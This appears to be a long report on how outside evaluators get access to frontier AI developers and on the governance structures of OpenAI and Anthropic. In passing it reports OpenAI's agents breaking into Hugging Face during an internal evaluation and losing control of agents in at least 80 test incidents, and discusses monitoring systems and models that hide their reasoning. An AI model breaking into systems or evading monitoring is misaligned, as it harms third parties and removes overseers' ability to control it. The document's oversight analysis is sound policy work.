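METR turns down developers' money, but if a developer shut it out, METR would lose access to the unreleased models and internal records that make its reports worth reading. It would probably also lose some of the donors and staff those reports attract. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, cannot address the pressure that evaluators' need for future access puts on their current work.

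The pressure is strongest when an evaluator is negotiating its next visit during the present one. Transluce, for example, began a six-week pilot at OpenAI in December while the details of a larger assessment in early 2027 were still undecided. METR had only a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second study of the company's monitoring systems. Even an honest evaluator in this position could choose a milder adjective or leave an awkward question for the next visit.

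So far, METR's record suggests that a prominent evaluator can resist pressure from the companies it evaluates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR deep access that August. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, so criticism has not ended the relationship.

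The same record provides little evidence about smaller evaluators. Journalists would notice if Anthropic dropped METR after a harsh review, but hardly anyone would notice if it stopped answering emails from a four-person group. Published reports also cannot show how many findings an evaluator softened or which evaluators were never invited.

### The September pledges

The terms have improved since METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, when METR had no right under its non-disclosure agreements to tell outsiders what it found. In September 2026 the two leading developers promised much more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period with some access to its systems and staff, and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access", and OpenAI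 endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, so some of them were setting out terms for their own future work. They wanted developers to meet at least five conditions:

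- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, gives them other significant business, or makes payment depend on what they find.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer admits more than one evaluation organisation, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
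- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer does not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach them.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and talk to relevant staff one to one.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition at Anthropic because it also has a large commercial partnership with the company to train its own staff on Claude. The letter also lets developers redact critical intellectual property but does not specify who settles disputes over what counts as critical.

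Developers and evaluators were soon arguing about this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Watching evaluators would help detect theft of secrets, but it would also discourage employees from speaking frankly to them.

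Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not apply to all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the removal of confidential information, not approval over full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

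### OpenAI's terms with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Zvi quotes the main terms of the other three. The table compares these terms with the Forum's letter. The access includes some checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

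| | Duration | Access | Interviews | Redaction | Right to describe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's letter | No minimum | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | One to one with relevant staff | Time-limited, for a few critical interests | Evaluators publish the nature of their access and the terms |
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Staff on an approved list; substantive talks with others go through OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and list what it could not assess |
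| METR | First phase covers one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No specific right in OpenAI's description | OpenAI removes confidential information before publication | Under OpenAI's stated practice, can disclose major redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected safety tests and their transcripts | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |
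| Goodfire | Open-ended | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No specific right in OpenAI's description | OpenAI removes confidential information before publication | Under OpenAI's stated practice, can disclose major redactions |

Some of these terms are better than critics of the programme suggest. Apollo's agreement rules out redacting a finding merely because it is embarrassing. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee will therefore learn from Transluce if an internal model deceives its users more often than the released ones do, although the public will not.

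Suppose an engineer tells Apollo in an interview that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Under its rule about interviews, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that Apollo cannot establish independently.

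#### The criticism and the replies

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow, although he considered its four projects a reasonable first step. The more serious gap, which Zvi pointed out, is that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR may learn a great deal about how one model misbehaved in training without learning whether managers ignored a warning about it.

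In an NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on assessors' contact with OpenAI employees. By her reading, only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees, and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. She added that interviews help to find an evaluator's blind spots. Slack access would help for a similar reason, because an evaluator that can only request particular documents has to know they exist, and so can miss problems that employees often learn about by coming across other people's discussions.

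OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools.

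Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's and described the pilot as a first step. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen visitors for security, but a developer that can reject people for conflicts of interest could also use that power to exclude a critic.

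OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Zvi thought that plausible. But they do not meet Altman's September pledge. An employee who could talk only to colleagues on a list and never read their messages would struggle to do the job.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had by then dismissed three safety researchers who worked with outsiders: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak and suspected the three of passing secrets about its model designs to Greenblatt. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear.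 OpenAI fired them about a week later, around the start of October.

OpenAI's research leaders said the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had admitted in an open letter. They said OpenAI had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that the researchers' use of it was not the only reason for the firings.

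All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company, and said OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him, only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning visible to people, and the three researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported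 it. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denied giving confidential information to The Information.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers cannot easily rebut an accusation whose details they say they do not know. The effect on evaluators may be much the same either way. After three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, an engineer who knows something awkward may decide it is safest to tell Apollo little. Korbak said that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the clear rules he proposes on what staff may tell an auditor, and through which channels, would also help OpenAI.

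The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not among these recipients.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic came closer to meeting its pledge, at least for one evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to a Reuters report that CNA carried, customers' data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their internal design) remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing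 the redacted material.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. The table also includes an earlier, separate METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | Duration | Access | Interviews | Redaction | Right to describe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed | 12 August to 29 October | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models' results | Yes | Any non-public information | METR reported that it had lost most of its key evidence |
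| METR, highest tier | Continuing from October | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories | Can dispute redactions publicly |
| Middle tier | Set for each evaluator | More information than the lowest tier | Set for each evaluator | Anthropic can redact, but has no right of approval | Can dispute redactions publicly |
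| SecureBio, lowest tier | One review | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication | Depends on that approval |

Leaving out architecture protects a valuable secret, but architecture is also the subject that most worried the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. They feared that new designs would let models reason at length without writing their thoughts down, and so remove one of the few ways to see what an AI agent is planning. METR could notice that a finished model writes less, but it would have more trouble warning that Anthropic had begun work on such a design, unless Anthropic's staff could tell METR about the work without describing the architecture.

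#### METR's November assessment

METR published its study of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing these findings, though they were uncomfortable for a company that was preparing to list on the stock market and whose chief executive had just called for AI development to slow down.

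It did remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR said it saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Its researchers disagreed about some of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Other experts need to see the data because those who have seen it are so unsure. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

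Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was speeding up the research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

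McCandlish's point about a roadmap is reasonable, and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest. It justifies keeping the details from rival developers, but not from a second evaluator or a government scientist who has signed a confidentiality agreement and could check whether METR read the evidence correctly.

Outside evaluations can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Companies may have redacted less here because evidence about misbehaving agents is worth less to a competitor than methods that make research faster.

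OpenAI imposed stricter publication terms on METR and Redwood's test of its agent monitoring that summer. The two researchers had three weeks and worked with company escorts and devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Anthropic's redactions in November were heavy, but readers knew about them.

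### The AEF-1 conditions

The Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to make such differences visible. The document, about 19 pages long, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Evaluators complete a checklist about the conditions they worked under, which readers can compare with those of other evaluations. Transluce has promised to document its OpenAI pilot this way. METR (2025) noted in a progress report that its staff contributed to AEF-1, so the organisation helped write the rules by which others judge its independence. Professions commonly help write their own rules, but this makes outside criticism of the rules valuable.

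Besides his objections about donors, Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist takes too narrow a view of employment. One of its questions is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left OpenAI last month or has a job offer from the company could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

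He gives examples from published evaluations. Someone who worked on METR's November assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his recent job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

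None of this shows that anyone evaluated a developer too leniently. METR's disclosures mentioned the job talks with Anthropic, so readers could learn of them despite the poorly worded question. Evaluators would also struggle to hire only people who have never worked at a developer, since many people learn how frontier models work there. But asking about the past four years would take almost no effort, and a person negotiating for a job at Anthropic could work on a different evaluation until the talks end.

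Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is harder to answer. AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose a rival's shareholding, so Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire would be acceptable if Goodfire disclosed it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company can join the discussion of a rival's product but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could copy this rule by letting staff with a financial interest explain technical points while others write the conclusions.

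### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

A better checklist would show readers how much a developer had withheld, but it would not force the developer to share anything. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for the laptops and office space, but it omits the law that requires banks to admit the examiners.

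The American nuclear industry shows how law can protect outside inspectors' access and independence. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at power plants, usually at least two at each site. Its long-standing rules require a plant's owner to give them office space and, once they pass the plant's security and radiation checks, immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. The owner must not warn staff that an inspector is coming, and cannot choose the inspectors, approve their interviews or edit their reports. The NRC moves inspectors to another plant after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Federal law also forbids owners from punishing workers who take safety concerns to the NRC.

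METR's employees at Anthropic have much of the same daily access as an inspector at a nuclear plant. But Anthropic granted that access and can withdraw it, whereas a plant owner that locked out an inspector would be breaking the law. An inspector's findings can also lead to a fine or an order to shut down the reactor. METR can publish its findings, but it depends on others to act on them.

Legal powers do little good if officials are reluctant to use them. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected dangerous cracking at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering it to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC instead let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector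 general found that the wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's resident inspectors at the plant also missed the damage as it developed.

### Assurance levels and European law

Readers also need to know how much confidence an evaluation deserves. A six-week pilot and a permanent posting can both end in a document called an independent assessment. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to tell such work apart:

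1. An audit of particular systems over a limited time, which relies heavily on information from the company.
2. A longer and broader audit that also covers how the company is run, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word.
3. Continuing oversight, with enough access for auditors to verify the company's important claims for themselves.
4. Continuous verification strong enough to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

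They recommended level one as a baseline for frontier AI and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels three and four would need methods that do not exist yet. Transluce's pilot seems closest to level one. METR's posting at Anthropic could reach level two if METR examines how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave. No current arrangement is close to level four, since a developer that approves the interviews and supplies the records could hide a great deal even from an honest evaluator.

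The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has some of the legal power that American evaluators lack. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. The experts must be independent of AI providers. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

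For routine testing, the EU still relies on evaluators whom the developers choose. Its 2025 code of practice commits the developers that signed it to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions that include failing to find a qualified one after a proper search. The Commission may also struggle to find qualified independent evaluators, because the few organisations able to test frontier models mostly work with developers by invitation. OpenAI could not refuse access to an expert sent by the Commission, but the expert would still have a reason to soften any criticism if their own employer hoped for an invitation the following year. The Commission could reduce this conflict by training and employing more evaluators of its own.

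## How non-profit control of a company or safety body is lost

METR can publish a warning about a model, but unless a government steps in, only the people who control the developer can make the developer stop. A non-profit that controlled a developer would be as free from shareholders as an evaluator is, and could also give the developer orders. OpenAI's founders tried this, and Anthropic's founders designed their own version after leaving OpenAI. Both arrangements still exist legally, but OpenAI's board found in 2023 that its legal power was of little use because it could not accept the consequences of using it.

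### The legal tools

An American charity must use its assets for the charitable purpose in its founding documents. It may own or sell a business, but the value must keep serving that purpose. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to the purpose. The beneficiaries of a charity for "humanity" cannot realistically go to court, so the state's attorney general supervises charities on their behalf and can sue directors who misuse the assets. Donors have much narrower rights to sue.

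A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also states a public purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered, the directors of a PBC must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter, his offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations. A PBC's directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but the law rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and courts defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal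 conflict of interest.

Special voting shares separate control from ownership. Suppose a company has a million ordinary shares with one vote each, and a charity holds one special share that elects four of the seven directors. Investors who bought every ordinary share still could not replace the majority of the board. But the special share gets its power from the company's charter, so the charity's control depends on who can amend the charter.

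### OpenAI from charity to the 2023 board fight

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations over its first several years, far too little to train the largest models. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the directors had no duty to make a profit for investors.

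Raising capital made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft, which by 2023 had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on. Employees held equity, and some were about to sell part of it at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

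OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models at a company with no charitable purpose, and the non-profit would have controlled a company without staff. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. Her position was weaker because a collapse would not have stopped the work, which gave even directors who cared only about safety a good reason to back down.

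A law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Still, employees with valuable equity would probably have resisted just as hard if the board had acted on safety grounds.

The board also had trouble getting information. It relied on the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviewed dangerous capabilities, for what it would need to know to overrule the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI's leadership appointed this panel and that its members served for only a year. He proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from dismissal, and that OpenAI set aside money for safety teams that did not depend on the company's growth. He modelled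 these safeguards on the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them. The safeguards would help a safety team report bad news, but they would not have saved the 2023 board, because most of the staff sided with Altman.

### The 2025 restructuring

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, and its investors had negotiated terms that pressed it to do so. Those who joined its October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could cut its 2025 investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not finished by the end of that year. OpenAI's directors could still refuse to convert, but they would have had to find the money elsewhere.

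Under OpenAI's first plan, the non-profit would have exchanged control for shares and become a large grant-making charity. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan, as Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) notes. Charities and labour groups also campaigned against it. One of them, the San Francisco Foundation, said in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that more than $300 billion in charitable assets was at stake. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and in October both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead.

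The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) gives the value of that stake at the time as $130 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but the cap on investors' profits is gone. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

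- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director must also be off it.
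- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stronger than ordinary PBC law, which only requires directors to balance competing interests. Its weakness is the overlap between the two boards. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so any who had approved a risky decision at the company would have had to overrule themselves at the charity. The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. If delaying a model had cut OpenAI's value by 10% in October 2025, the Foundation's stake would have lost $13 billion that it could have spent on charitable work.

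The power to halt releases also does little to prevent harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The committee could have prevented this only by examining how OpenAI isolated its tests. OpenAI later shelved its next Astra model over safety worries, in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but it is evidence of the Foundation's control only if the Foundation's committee influenced the decision.

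### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk, one of OpenAI's main early donors, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken the charity's promises and enriched themselves. He sought up to $150 billion, Altman's removal, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that his donations came without conditions and that he had once supported a for-profit structure. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

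The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on the substance of Musk's allegations. According to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. After less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still open after the verdict.

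Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to protect a charity that changes gradually. A donor who sued OpenAI in 2019 would have faced the objection that the non-profit was still in charge. By the time the harm was easier to argue, part of the period for suing had run out. An attorney general can normally act earlier, but California's asked the court to remove him from Musk's case (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025), which left Musk, a rival of OpenAI, to argue on behalf of the public.

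The same attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. A coalition of more than 50 organisations had asked him in May to reopen the 2025 deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), but his lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face break-in and what the state says were at least 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the suit names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

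Neither ground depends on the 2025 conditions. California could bring the same claims against a developer that had never been a charity. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that Bonta had signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. He may have preferred general law because it was easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public than that a committee had failed in its duties. No court has yet had to decide how much the conditions require.

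California wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. The court orders would matter more for safety than the fines. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

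### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been owned by a charity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of its directors. The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They include the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

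Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). La Nación reports that the trust elects only three directors outright. It nominates the fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Shareholders elect the other three. If the trust's three directors wanted to stop a release and the shareholders' three wanted to go ahead, the decision would fall to the fourth director, whom that committee had approved.

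The founders also control a majority of shareholder votes on general matters, because their joint company, Founder LLC, holds one Class F share with 50.1% of those votes. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four people can decide how that majority is cast.

The trustees cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade the directors to dismiss him, or replace directors who refused. Gadinis doubts that they could always remove a majority of the directors.

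#### What can override the trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell, for instance, whether Amazon and Google could together abolish the trust.

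Anthropic's listing made it clearer who can override its trust, and changed where the threat comes from. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, but mostly in shares without general voting rights. The founders can override the trust if they act together with employees, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus. Employees vote through special Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This arrangement is an improvement because it protects the trust from outside investors, but it offers much less protection from Anthropic's own managers and staff. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 largely because managers and staff opposed it.

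The founders also have a lot of money at stake. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined holding at about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If a safety delay cut the share price by 20%, they would lose about $30 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so most of that loss would come out of future donations. Their personal loss would be about $6 billion, which most people would still find hard to ignore.

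#### What the stock market changes

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so they influence Anthropic mainly through the share price, which affects employees' wealth and how cheaply the company can raise money. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover less than two years of payments at that rate if other income stopped. If Anthropic paused development, it could still sell its existing models, but customers might leave if competitors kept improving.

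According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the filing warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial results. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told. Gadinis also expects a public company to disclose more, because investors will ask questions and securities law requires accurate answers.

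Listing also makes the duty to balance profit and public benefit easier to enforce. In an unlisted Delaware PBC, shareholders need at least 2% of the stock to sue over that duty, which at Anthropic's offer price would have cost more than $20 billion. In a listed PBC, $2 million worth of stock is enough. But a shareholder could use the same right to argue that the directors cared too little about profit.

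As a "controlled company", Anthropic is exempt from the usual Nasdaq rule that independent directors handle board nominations. Its nominating committee includes its president Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The founders' special share expires once most of them have left, and the trust will then have much more power. Zvi thinks the trust is sound on governance but not strongly focused on AI safety, which will matter more if it ever runs the company.

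#### The pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and no longer committed to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

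Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that promises by one company alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The argument has force, because a pause by one developer might delay a dangerous system by only a few months. But competitors were also racing ahead in 2023, and an unconditional pledge matters most when it is hard to keep.

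The pledge did not legally bind Anthropic because it was only a company policy. The board could amend it after consulting the trust, even without the trust's consent. Nobody outside Anthropic had a right to enforce it.

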